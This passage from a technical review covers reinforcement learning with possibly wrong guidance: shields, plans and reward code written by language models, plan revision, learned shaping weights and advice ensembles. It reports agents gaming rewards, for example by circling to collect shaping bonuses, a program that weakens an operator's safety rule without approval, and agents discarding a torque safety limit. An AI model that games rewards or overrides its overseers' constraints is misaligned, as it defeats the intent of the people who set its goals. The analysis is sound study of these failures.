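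The mask forbade switching off unless the forecast load was high. Without it, the agent succeeded on none of 100 test days, however accurate the forecasts were. With the strictest mask, it succeeded on 100% of days when forecasts were perfect and still on 34% when they were noisiest, even though the noise often made the mask wrong. For example, at a true load of 1.25, just above the limit of 1.24, the mask would forbid the necessary switch-off about 45% of the time under the noisiest forecasts.

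In an inventory task, whether masks helped depended on the cost of a lost sale relative to storage. The masks kept orders close to those of a standard ordering rule, or at least as large. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one step, the masks reduced average costs by about 2% to 5%. When the two cost the same, the rule was a poorer guide, and the masks raised costs by about 4% with fixed delivery times and 9% to 16% with random ones. Stappert and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

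The strongest reason to prohibit an action is that trying it even once could do serious harm. Shaping changes what an agent learns from an accident but doesn't prevent the accident. If the dangerous route earns the most task reward, taking it also remains the best policy under potential-based shaping. An ordinary penalty can change that if it is large enough, but the agent may still have to experience the harm to learn from it.

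*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with shields in five simulated environments, with 100 runs per setting. In one environment, the agent earns reward by passing checkpoints near a gravity well. Despite a strong penalty for crashing, 99.2% of episodes under the unshielded agent's final policy were unsafe. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 19.86.

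If the environment is a program, its code can supply an accurate model for the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that does this for MiniGrid tasks with lava and moving opponents. A physical robot's environment has no code to copy, so the shield inherits any errors in the guidance provider's model.

### Shields that allow for error

Several recent methods build this uncertainty into the shield. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each transition probability and then plan for the worst case. Suppose an action has led to no accidents in 20 tries. A simple estimate puts the risk at zero, but the 95% confidence interval that they use reaches up to 17%. After 200 tries without an accident it reaches only 1.8%. (Their shields need more data than this because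 the error allowance has to cover every transition at once.)

The experiments covered two versions of each of three tasks, with three training runs per setting. Shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were limited. The worst-case shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward at first, and sometimes these shields could not be built from small samples. With more data, the agents' rewards came close to those earned with a shield that had the true probabilities. All the data came from a simulator before training began, so the method still needs a safe way to collect data outside a simulator.

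Brorholt and colleagues instead update the shield as the agent learns. They found that a cautious shield can block an action because there is little data about it, which keeps the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the shield. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield when exploring, which it does 5% of the time. In a 100-step episode, this leaves about five steps with no protection against accidents.

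This shield prevented accidents about as well as one with the true probabilities in most of the environments, but it could reduce the reward. Near the gravity well, its final policy earned 8.27, less than half the reward earned with the true probabilities. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 made the final policy completely safe but lowered its reward to −2.32. In another environment, more frequent updates increased the reward, so no single schedule was best for all of them.

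The shield's effectiveness also depends on how far ahead the program looks. In a task where the agent commits to one of two roads for 100 steps, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or less did not prevent it from taking the dangerous road. Its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the provider knows which transitions are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. A walled-up door violates that assumption. One version of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method can learn which transitions exist if someone can give a minimum probability for any real transition. Without such a minimum, no number of failed attempts proves that the door will never open.

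Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, address false beliefs about what can happen. Their program monitors the provider's assumptions. When one fails, the program rewrites it and computes a new shield. If no shield can then enforce all the original rules, the program also weakens a rule.

One test involves a mine pump, which must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, to avoid an explosion. The provider assumes that high water and methane never occur together. A fixed shield enforcing both rules worked in every training run but failed once high water and methane occurred together, because it could not satisfy both rules. Across ten runs, the self-repairing shield always satisfied the revised rules, and its agent earned about the same reward. Two methods that learn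 to obey safety limits without a shield also succeeded in training, but satisfied the revised rules only 1% of the time after the change.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the false assumption was about how fast the submarine uses oxygen. The fixed shields again failed almost completely when consumption doubled below a certain oxygen level. The self-repairing shield always kept the submarine supplied and earned an average reward of 58.8, compared with 75.6 for a shield built with the correct assumption. The two methods without shields were also safe, but earned only about 20.

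The repair starts only after the program has observed a violation, which may be too late if the first one is catastrophic. It can also change what the provider asked for. In the mine, the revised rule requires pumping only when there is no methane, which risks flooding to avoid an explosion. A mine operator would probably agree to this change, but the program makes it without the operator's approval.

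## Using guidance written by language and vision models

A language model can supply guidance for tasks that no expert has described, because its training text covers many things, such as keys, doors and kitchens. But this knowledge is general and may not match the agent's particular environment. Doors usually open, so a model is likely to recommend a walled-up door unless its prompt mentions the wall.

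Models can give guidance in four main ways, each with its own assumptions and errors:

| What the model writes | What this assumes | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The prompt describes the objects and actions correctly, and a program can detect completed steps | Nonexistent objects, skipped preconditions, wording that the program does not recognise |
| Scores or comparisons of states | A caption or image shows everything relevant to progress | Misread images, answers that depend on the order of the images |
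| Actions, or values for them | The model can predict what each action does | Impossible or pointless moves |
| Reward code | The prompt documents the environment's variables | Invented variables, wrong action numbers, rewards the agent can collect without finishing |

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* summarises work by Klissarov and colleagues (2025) that tested different ways of getting guidance from a model. Learning a reward from the model's comparisons worked best, although the learned reward was noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Numerical rewards requested directly from the model missed details in complex environments, and the model's predictions about dynamics were unreliable.

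### Plans made of single moves

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) published an early study of plans written by language models, *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They first used a *deterministic abstraction*, which keeps the task's states and actions but removes its randomness. For a key-and-door task, the prompt describes a 3 × 3 maze as three rows of words, gives the direction the agent is facing, and lists five possible actions. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, facing left, with the key directly above it. The shortest plan has 11 actions, beginning with a right turn.

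Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B) were asked to write complete plans for three small mazes. Of the 12 combinations of model and maze, only two produced a valid plan, both in an empty room.

The paper then adds a *verifier*, a program that encodes the rules of the maze and checks the model's actions one at a time. In its example, the model first outputs "pickup key". The verifier rejects this because the agent is not facing the key. It then lists the possible actions and prompts the model again, and the model outputs "turn right".

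With the verifier, all four models reached the goal in the empty room, but only GPT-3.5 solved the key-and-door maze. In a third maze, where the agent must avoid lava, the paper's text reports success for all four models, but its table has no result for Claude Haiku.

The verifier rejected impossible actions but not pointless ones. Some models repeated legal moves until they reached the 30-step limit. In the empty room, GPT-3.5's plans averaged 20 actions with the verifier and 5 without it.

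To turn a plan into a shaping reward, Bhambri and colleagues gave a potential to each pair of state and action in it. The reward at step t is

Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The agent discounts this by γᵗ, so the potential it receives at one step cancels at the next. The paper tests agents trained with PPO and A2C, a related algorithm, in random versions of the mazes, with five runs per setting. Complete plans sped up learning most in the key-and-door maze and somewhat less in the lava maze, but made little difference in the empty room. Incomplete plans did not help. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, without summary numbers.

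### Plans made of subgoals

For longer tasks, the researchers used a *hierarchical abstraction*, in which one action stands for a whole subgoal, such as fetching a key. They described the household, Mario and Minecraft-like tasks in PDDL, a standard planning language similar to STRIPS.

The models did much better with this description, but the verifier often made their plans worse. These are the average fractions of subgoals reached in three runs by two of the models:

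| Task | Claude Haiku, whole plan | Claude Haiku, with verifier | Llama 3 8B, whole plan | Llama 3 8B, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Mario | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Minecraft | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Bhambri and colleagues suspect that writing a whole plan is easier for some models than choosing one action at a time. The verified method also limited the number of corrections, so a model could run out of attempts partway through.

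In this case the potential was the number of subgoals completed. Q-learning agents with a complete plan learned much faster than agents without guidance. Even a plan with one correct subgoal out of four or five helped, unlike the incomplete plans of single moves. (The printed shaping formula has no discount factor, so the policy-invariance theorem does not strictly apply to it.)

The partial plans left out useful steps but included no harmful ones. The planning description for Mario also mentioned the hidden key, which was missing from the expert's plan in the earlier experiments. The learning results therefore show that an incomplete plan can help, but not how an agent performs with a false one.

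A verifier also needs correct information about the environment. If its rules say that the walled-up door opens, it will approve a plan that goes through the door. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft the rules, but acknowledge that the draft may contain errors. If the same model writes both the rules and the plan, both may contain the same mistake, and the verifier would then miss it.

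The household task may contain an error of this kind. Its PDDL description requires the robot to open the door before charging, but the written description lists charging first. The paper does not state whether the order matters in the environment.

### Steps that the program cannot recognise

A sensible plan can still fail if its wording does not match the program that detects completed steps. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) asked the language model Qwen-2.5 14B to write plans for 20 gridworld tasks. The model's plans covered 54.8% of the steps in plans written by people. They averaged 8 steps, of which 5.3 had no match in the human plans, which averaged about 3.6 steps. The researchers matched steps by comparing words, so an unmatched step was not necessarily wrong. Many unmatched steps were small movements, such as turning to face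 a wall.

The program used the model's plans to train an agent on a key-and-door task, and it looked for phrases such as "unlock the door" in the steps. None of the steps matched, so the agent stayed on the first subgoal in all three runs. A potential based on completed steps would never have risen, however well the agent did.

The agent with the plan succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for an unguided agent. The confidence intervals overlapped, and training lasted only 30,000 steps for a task that usually needs about 500,000. The researchers also switched off the shaping reward because calling the model at every step would have taken weeks, so the result does not measure the effect of wrong potentials.

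Positive results can be just as hard to interpret. *Plan-and-Execute* (Li, Zhang and Cui, 2026) used a language model to divide instructions into subgoals, which the agent received as inputs. On the harder version of a task that involves finding and using a magic wand, this method scored 0.62, compared with 0.1 for an agent rewarded for novelty and 0 for PPO. But the agent also had a different neural network for combining text and images, and the paper did not test false plans. We therefore cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the plans rather than the network, or how much harm errors in the plans would cause.

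### Scores as potentials

Hounwanou and colleagues also propose asking a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to its current subgoal g. They multiply this score by a constant to get a potential Φ(s, g), and use γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) as the shaping reward. They claim that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are.

The proof works only while the subgoal stays fixed, because the terms no longer cancel when it changes. Suppose fetching the key raises the score for "get the key" to 1, and the score for the next subgoal, "open the door", is 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and a multiplier of 1, the agent receives 0.99 on arrival and then loses only 0.099 after discounting. It keeps 0.891, nearly as much as a typical goal reward of 1. If the planner later assigns the same subgoal again, the agent may be able to collect this bonus repeatedly. The terms cancel again if the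 shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), where g′ is the new subgoal.

The researchers checked their claim in a three-state environment and found the same best policy with all four potentials they tried, one of which had values 10 to 20 times the goal reward. This does not show that every potential is safe in their implementation, because the subgoal never changed and the reported values imply that the final state kept its potential instead of having it set to zero. If that potential had been −3, the best policy would have been to move back and forth between the other two states forever.

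### Comparing pictures, including with wrong answers

A model may find it easier to compare two states than to score one. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a vision-language model looks at pairs of images from training and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network then learns a score r for each image so that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

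exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, this probability is 0.73. The potential is the score mapped into the range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1. The cap also limits how long an error takes to unlearn. In the earlier calculation with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an estimate that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.5 in 59 tries, while one that starts at 2 takes 138.

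The paper measured the accuracy of the comparisons on seven simulated robot tasks, using 10,000 ordered pairs of images for each. Accuracy was highest for opening a microwave, at 75.3%, and lowest for opening a drawer, at 47.7%. Always choosing the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders.

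Agents with this potential learned faster than unguided agents on five of the tasks, with five runs per method. On the other two, opening a drawer and opening a door, the comparisons were no better than chance and the improvement was small. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the learned score directly as a reward. The researchers added the task reward to it for a fair comparison. This version helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, including pressing a button, where the potential-based method did well.

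The most direct test of model error replaced the model's comparisons with correct ones and then reversed a chosen share of them. The task was to open a door, with 20 training runs at each accuracy level. Agents learned faster once accuracy reached 60%. Below 50%, they tended to start out worse than unguided agents, but according to the paper, all the guided agents did better overall, even when every comparison was wrong.

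The researchers suggest that the false guidance still made exploration more efficient. Positive potentials may have encouraged exploration as high starting values do, although Wiewiora's equivalence may not hold for these agents' neural networks. Training with the same positive potential in every non-final state would help test this.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task and one pattern of errors. At 60% accuracy the errors are random, so they partly average out over many comparisons. But a model that mistakes a painted door for a real one would repeat the error in every image of that door. The test with every answer reversed includes systematic errors, but it doesn't cover a potential that is right almost everywhere and strongly favours one dead end.

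### Methods that give up policy invariance

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses milestones to turn comparisons into potentials. A program creates the milestones from a task description and one successful demonstration, and a pretrained model then finds the most advanced milestone the agent has matched. The method therefore assumes that the demonstration is still valid in the agent's environment.

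Seven models were tested on two text-based environments: ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments. The models picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with less than 20% for guessing.

The training method is designed to keep the potentials from cancelling. It calculates rewards with the usual γ but adds them up with a smaller discount factor, γρ, so progress during an attempt still counts. With ρ = 1, the potentials cancel as usual. With ρ = 0.5 and the maze potentials from earlier, entering D and waiting there earns 1.14, while the detour earns −0.08. An agent trained this way would learn to wait at the wall, and more training would not correct it.

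Across three language-model agents and two environments, the method raised success rates by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over training on final outcomes alone. The model that supplied the potentials chose the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, but the average gain was about 5.1 points in each. This suggests that the method tolerates some error, but the environments differ in other ways, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy within either one.

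### Generated reward code

Reward code gives a model more freedom, because the function can reward any event and does not have to subtract that reward later. Generated code can either add to the task reward or replace it, a distinction Bahrpeyma makes between methods. Two well-known systems are Eureka, which searches through many candidate programs by training agents on them, and Text2Reward, which writes code from a description of the task and environment. Neither restricts its rewards to differences in potential, so an error in the reward can change which policy is best.

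Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared reward code written by Claude Haiku 4.5 with no shaping, using PPO and ten runs per method. The revised code in the last column had up to three rounds of correction:

| Gridworld task | No shaping | First version of the code | Revised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Cross four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |
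| Key and door, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| Key and door, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

The code helped most where an unguided agent rarely succeeded. In the first two tasks, the first version lowered the success rate by nearly three standard errors, so chance is fairly unlikely to explain the drop. Wrong information about the environment may not be the cause either, since a reward written by people did even worse in the four-room task, at 17.7%. The comparison measures the effect of the whole reward function, not of factual errors alone.

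Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the reward programs. Some programs used the wrong number for an action or read variables that the documentation did not mention. A complete description of the interface eliminated these errors in a later test. Other programs gave too much reward for routine behaviour. One gave 0.02 for every forward action, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With the study's γ of 0.99, moving forward forever yields a total discounted reward of up to 2, about twice the reward for finishing.

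The researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes, then sent the model the agent's results so that it could revise the code. They included warnings about likely faults, such as high reward with little success. Much of the benefit may have come from the prompt's general list of common mistakes to avoid. On the corridor task, success was 11.5% when the model received only numerical results, 70.7% with the list added and 86.7% with specific warnings as well, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The warnings could also be wrong. In a test with only three runs, turning off the warning about high reward and low success raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

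A designer can keep much of the flexibility of generated code by asking the model to write the potential function Φ(s) instead of the reward. A fixed program can then compute the potential-based shaping reward from Φ, so errors in the generated code could slow learning but could not make walking in circles the best policy.

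## Detecting and discounting wrong guidance during training

A potential-based reward limits the damage from a wrong belief but doesn't correct the belief. An agent that has hit the walled-up door a hundred times still receives shaping rewards based on the door being open. Several methods use evidence from training to correct the guidance or reduce its influence. Most of them need a signal that something is wrong, such as a planned step that the agent never completes or a low task reward, and they leave errors that don't produce this signal in place.

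### Checking the steps of a plan

In *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013) gave agents a way to correct a plan while learning from it. They used Grześ and Kudenko's flag maze, with plans that included nonexistent flags.

One false flag can spoil the rest of a plan, because each later step lists every flag that the agent should have by then. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) gives a small example. The maze contains only flag A, but the planner's knowledge wrongly includes a flag C in room C. The plan sends the agent to room C first, and all seven steps after that require flag C, so the agent can never match them and gets no credit for collecting flag A. Deleting flag C leaves a plan of four steps, all possible.

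The program finds such errors by calculating a confidence value for each flag after every episode. The paper defines this value as the number of times the agent has found the flag divided by the number of times it has failed. However, in the worked example the value is 1 after one success and no failures, which suggests that the divisor is the total number of attempts. If the value is below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking.

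A low value doesn't prove that the flag is missing, since an untrained agent also fails to find real flags. The program therefore waits a few hundred episodes before it checks anything, and it deletes a flag only after a search:

1. When the agent enters the room where the flag should be, it stops following its policy and tries every move once in every cell of the room that it can reach.
2. If it runs out of untried moves in a cell or steps out of the room, the program puts it back in a cell with untried moves.
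3. If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the confidence value and normal training continues.
4. If the agent has tried everything without finding the flag, the program deletes it from the planner's facts and computes a new plan.

The agent doesn't update its Q-values during the search, so the random moves don't affect its policy. Each move and each jump counts as a step. The original maze had 234 cells in seven areas, so searching an average area takes up to about 130 moves, plus the jumps.

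Efthymiadis and colleagues tested plans with one, two and three non-existent flags, running each test ten times for 50,000 episodes. Agents that did not revise the plan performed below their potential throughout. Agents that revised it underperformed for only a few hundred episodes, then matched agents that had a correct plan from the start. Tests with up to eight non-existent flags gave similar results. These comparisons did not include an agent without a plan, so they show that correcting a faulty plan is better than keeping it, but not whether the faulty plan was worse than no plan.

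At the walled-up door, a search would need only one bump per action, whereas unlearning the potential took 138 updates per action.

One bump is enough only if the environment isn't random. If a real door stuck on 90% of attempts, the agent would have to fail 29 times in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. The search also relies on a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier state. Efthymiadis and colleagues suggest that a physical robot would instead use its sensors to decide where to look, such as places its camera can't see.

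The 2013 paper also covers plans that leave out real flags. If the agent picks up a flag that isn't in the plan, the program adds it to the planner's facts and plans again. In tests, these agents also performed nearly as well as agents with a correct plan within a few hundred episodes. This correction needs no search, but the agent has to come across the flag by chance, and the program has to recognise that it matters.

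In the doctoral thesis *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, Efthymiadis (2014) reports that revision also helped agents in the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*.

### Correcting a map with probabilities

In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015) removed the need for searches and resets. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment's states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An abstract MDP is a coarse version, in which a state might be "in room D with flag D" and a transition might be "room A to hall A". The program calculates the value of every abstract state and uses those values as potentials.

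After each episode, it updates the probability P of every transition on the map:

- P ← P + α(1 − P) if the agent made the transition during the episode
- P ← P + α(0 − P) if it did not

If the provider didn't know about a transition, the program adds it to the map and gives it a probability of 1. The program then recalculates the values for the next episode. With α = 0.1, the probability of going through a walled-up door falls from 1 to below 0.1 after 22 episodes.

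This rule doesn't account for whether the agent tried to make the transition, so a real door that the agent never approaches loses probability as fast as a false one. P therefore measures how often the agent uses a route, which may be very different from how often the route works. While the agent waits at the wall, the probability the map assigns to the detour also falls.

The method nevertheless did well in the flag maze, where Efthymiadis and Kudenko trained each type of agent 30 times. In the hardest test, the map had missing flags, extra flags, misplaced flags and wrong connections between rooms, and sometimes contained no correct facts. Agents with revision still performed about as well as agents with a correct map.

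When the only error was two to six extra flags, even agents without revision did as well as agents with a correct map. Efthymiadis and Kudenko explain that the map gives every state a value and so offers many routes to the goal. An agent that cannot follow one route still receives guidance along another, whereas an agent with a single plan receives none after the first impossible step.

They also tested the method in a random environment, a simulated building where a small drone searches for a villain. The drone receives a reward of 1,000 for finding the villain and −50 if the enemy catches it. Away from the safe route, the chance of detection is 40% to 60% in rooms and 70% to 90% in corridors. The maps for four buildings contained two to five errors each, such as a missing room or corridors wrongly marked as safe.

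Agents with revision soon performed almost as well as those with a correct map. Agents without revision took around 1,000 episodes to find the best policy in most buildings, and in one building they took more than 4,000 to start improving. Unguided agents did not find a good policy in the first 3,000 episodes. After 15,000 episodes, all the agents performed equally well. Revision therefore saved training time but did not improve final performance, as expected from the policy-invariance theorem.

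### Learning how much weight to give each reward

A program can also leave the provider's facts alone and learn how much to use the rewards based on them. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping reward f by a learned weight z. The agent trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a).

A weight of 1 leaves the shaping reward unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The weight can differ for each state and action.

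The program has to solve two problems, one inside the other. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy and φ for those in the weight function:

- *Lower level:* find the θ that maximises the expected return from r + zf, with φ fixed.
- *Upper level:* find the φ for which the resulting policy earns the highest expected return from r alone.

In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy and improving the weights. To improve the weights, it needs the gradient of the task return J, meaning the direction in which a small change to φ would increase J fastest. Hu and colleagues show that this is

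∇J = E[∇ log π(s, a) × Q(s, a)],

where both gradients are with respect to φ, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action under the task reward. E is the average over the states and actions that the agent encounters. The formula combines how a change in the weights would affect the probability of each action with how valuable that action is for the task.

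The weights affect the policy only through training, so the program cannot calculate their effect exactly. Hu and colleagues propose three approximations. *Explicit mapping* gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, which makes their effect easy to calculate. *Meta-gradient learning* calculates how the weights changed the latest policy update. *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also includes the weights' effects on earlier updates, so it is more complete but requires more computation.

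A simplified version of the walled-up door shows how meta-gradient learning works. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between waiting at the door, which earns no task reward, and taking the detour, which is worth 0.590. It chooses the door with probability p, and the shaping reward for that choice is 1. With a learning rate of 1, a policy update changes the agent's preference for the door by

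p(1 − p)(z − 0.590).

Increasing z by a small amount therefore increases the preference by p(1 − p) times that amount. A higher preference lowers the task return at a rate of 0.590 × p(1 − p). Multiplying the two effects gives a gradient of approximately

−0.590 × [p(1 − p)]².

The gradient is negative, so the program lowers the weight. At p = 0.5 the gradient is −0.037, but it is about 640 times smaller if the agent already chooses the door 99% of the time, so the correction works best early, before the agent has settled into following the wrong advice. If the agent has never reached the goal, its estimate for the detour is 0 instead of 0.590, which makes the gradient 0 and leaves the weight unchanged.

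### Tests with harmful shaping rewards

Hu and colleagues tested the method in a version of Cart Pole where episodes last at most 200 steps and the only task reward is −1 when the pole falls. The helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the pole's tilt, and the harmful one gave −0.1 for the same push. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

When the agent could choose any amount of force, explicit mapping eventually kept the pole up for about 130 steps. The two meta-gradient methods reached about 180, close to PPO without shaping. In a version with a fixed set of actions, they did better than unshaped PPO. Adding the harmful reward directly gave poor results throughout. The learned weights became negative, which turned the harmful reward back into a helpful one.

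This test is easier than most real mismatches because the harmful reward was the exact opposite of good advice. Reversing a reward for the walled-up door would keep the agent away from D, but it wouldn't guide it to the detour.

Another test used random shaping rewards between −1 and 1, which contain no useful advice to recover. With the fixed set of actions, all three methods reached about 150 steps. This was better than the other shaping methods but below the 170 steps that unshaped PPO had reached, so the agents had not fully overcome the effect of the random rewards.

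Hu and colleagues also compared their methods with a single weight for the whole shaping reward. Learning was faster with the single weight when the reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. Separate weights did better when the reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left. A single weight may therefore be enough when the whole source is in doubt, while separate weights suit guidance that is wrong in only a few places.

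The method also loses potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy will not change. If the weight varies between states, the weighted reward is usually no longer a difference in potential, even if f was one. The best policy under the combined reward may then be different, and the agent depends on the upper level to detect the change.

The method can also discard guidance that the provider wanted the agent to follow. In five tasks with simulated robots, the shaping reward penalised an average torque above 0.25. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the two meta-gradient methods first reduced the torque, then increased it again, and earned far more task reward than the alternatives. But earlier researchers had used this torque limit as a safety constraint. If a provider wanted gentle movements for safety, the agent would have earned the higher return by moving less gently than the provider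 intended.

### Turning any advice into a potential

Many people would find it easier to reward good actions than to assign a potential to every state. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such reward into a changing potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, show that the method's guarantee is false.

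Let A(s, a) be the advice, a reward for taking action a in state s. The program learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), in the same way as it learns Q-values, but with −A as the reward. The agent receives the shaping reward

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is its next action. Once the second set of values has settled, on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward is then A(s, a). The agent therefore receives the advice as an ordinary reward, even though the reward is written as a difference in potential.

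This gives policy invariance for any advice only if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, because the potential depends on the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that only the initial potential mattered, so starting it at zero made the correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues found that this is true only for the first step of training, after which the agent has to add back the current potential.

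In the maze, suppose the advice gives a reward of 1 for entering D and 1 for each step spent there. Once Φ settles, waiting at the wall forever is worth 10 and the detour is worth 0.590, so without the correction the agent learns to wait. This may also explain why the 2015 method did as badly as directly added rewards when Hu and colleagues tested it with harmful guidance.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid of four cells, where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the corrected version converged to the best policy, while agents using the 2015 method did not, even with more exploration at the start.

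But the correction removed the benefit of good advice. In the same grid, with advice to move towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The potential becomes more negative as the agent learns about positive advice, and the agent adds back the latest value rather than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction is therefore too negative, so the agent undervalues the recommended actions.

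### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns the long-term value of the advice, −Φ, separately. When it isn't exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The factor ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent chooses actions by their task value alone, so bad advice cannot change the best policy.

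PIES found the best policy in the four-cell grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice in that grid, in a 20 × 20 gridworld and in Cart Pole. But the researchers tested bad advice only in the four-cell grid, where an agent can explore everything quickly.

They also tuned C to suit the advice. The best value was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice, so the bad advice lost all influence ten times sooner. Someone who doesn't know that the advice is wrong has no reason to choose the smaller value. PIES doesn't detect errors, and its fading schedule doesn't depend on what happens in training.

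The size of the advice also matters. In the maze with a reward of 1 per step in D, waiting at the wall is worth 10 more than the detour under the advice, while the detour is worth at most 0.590 more than waiting under the task reward. The agent starts to prefer the detour only when ξ falls below 0.059, after about 94% of the fading period. If random exploration has nearly stopped by then, the agent may have little chance of finding the detour.

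### Combining several sources

When several providers give guidance, a program can compare what they provide. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) trained four learners together. One used only the task reward, and the others each had a different shaping reward, such as one for height or speed. The learners voted on which action to take. The combination matched or beat the best single shaping reward at every stage of training, and it could follow one shaping reward early and another later. These rewards differed in usefulness, but none was based on a false belief about the environment.

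*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018) uses probabilities instead of votes to learn, during training, which combination of experts to trust. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, described this as a gradual shift of belief towards the most accurate expert. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) explains that if each expert supplies a potential, the combination is also a potential and preserves the best policy.

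Such a shift can follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Suppose one provider believes the door exists and gives D a potential of 2, while another knows about the wall and gives it 0. If the program trusts them equally, the combined potential is 1. Then the agent gets a result that is four times as likely if the second provider is right. The first provider's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the combined potential falls to 0.4. A second such result reduces the potential to 0.12. Because the potential changes during training, the program needs Devlin and Kudenko's version of the shaping reward.

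Reweighting cannot help if every provider makes the same mistake. Two people with the same outdated floor plan will both rate D too highly, and any average of their potentials will also be too high at D. Several language models given the same incomplete description may also produce the same wrong answer.

According to the change notes for *bayesian reward shaping*, the code published by Gimelfarb and colleagues, an earlier version had a critical error. It performed one of the calculations for updating the beliefs about experts in the wrong order. Anyone who reuses the code should check which version they have. It is unclear whether the error affected the results in the paper.

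*Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* describes a related method that starts with a Bayesian belief about the environment's rewards and trains the agent on the average of that belief. In a simple version, a belief that D gives a reward of 1 might count as much as ten observations. If the true reward is 0, the average falls to 0.5 after ten visits and to 0.1 after 90. A stronger initial belief would take longer to correct.

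### Advice with a stated confidence

Advisors sometimes know which parts of their guidance are doubtful. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let them express that doubt. The test task is to cross a frozen lake, a 12 × 12 grid where 20% of the cells are holes. An advisor rates some cells from −2 to 2, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1.

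The program uses the ratings once, before training, to change the agent's initial policy. It divides each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A rating of 2 with u = 0.2 becomes a belief of 0.8, for example, and a rating of −2 becomes a disbelief of 0.8. If the agent would move to the cell with probability p, the program's rule for combining opinions changes this to

p / (p + (1 − p)u) for a rating of 2, and pu / (1 − p + pu) for a rating of −2.

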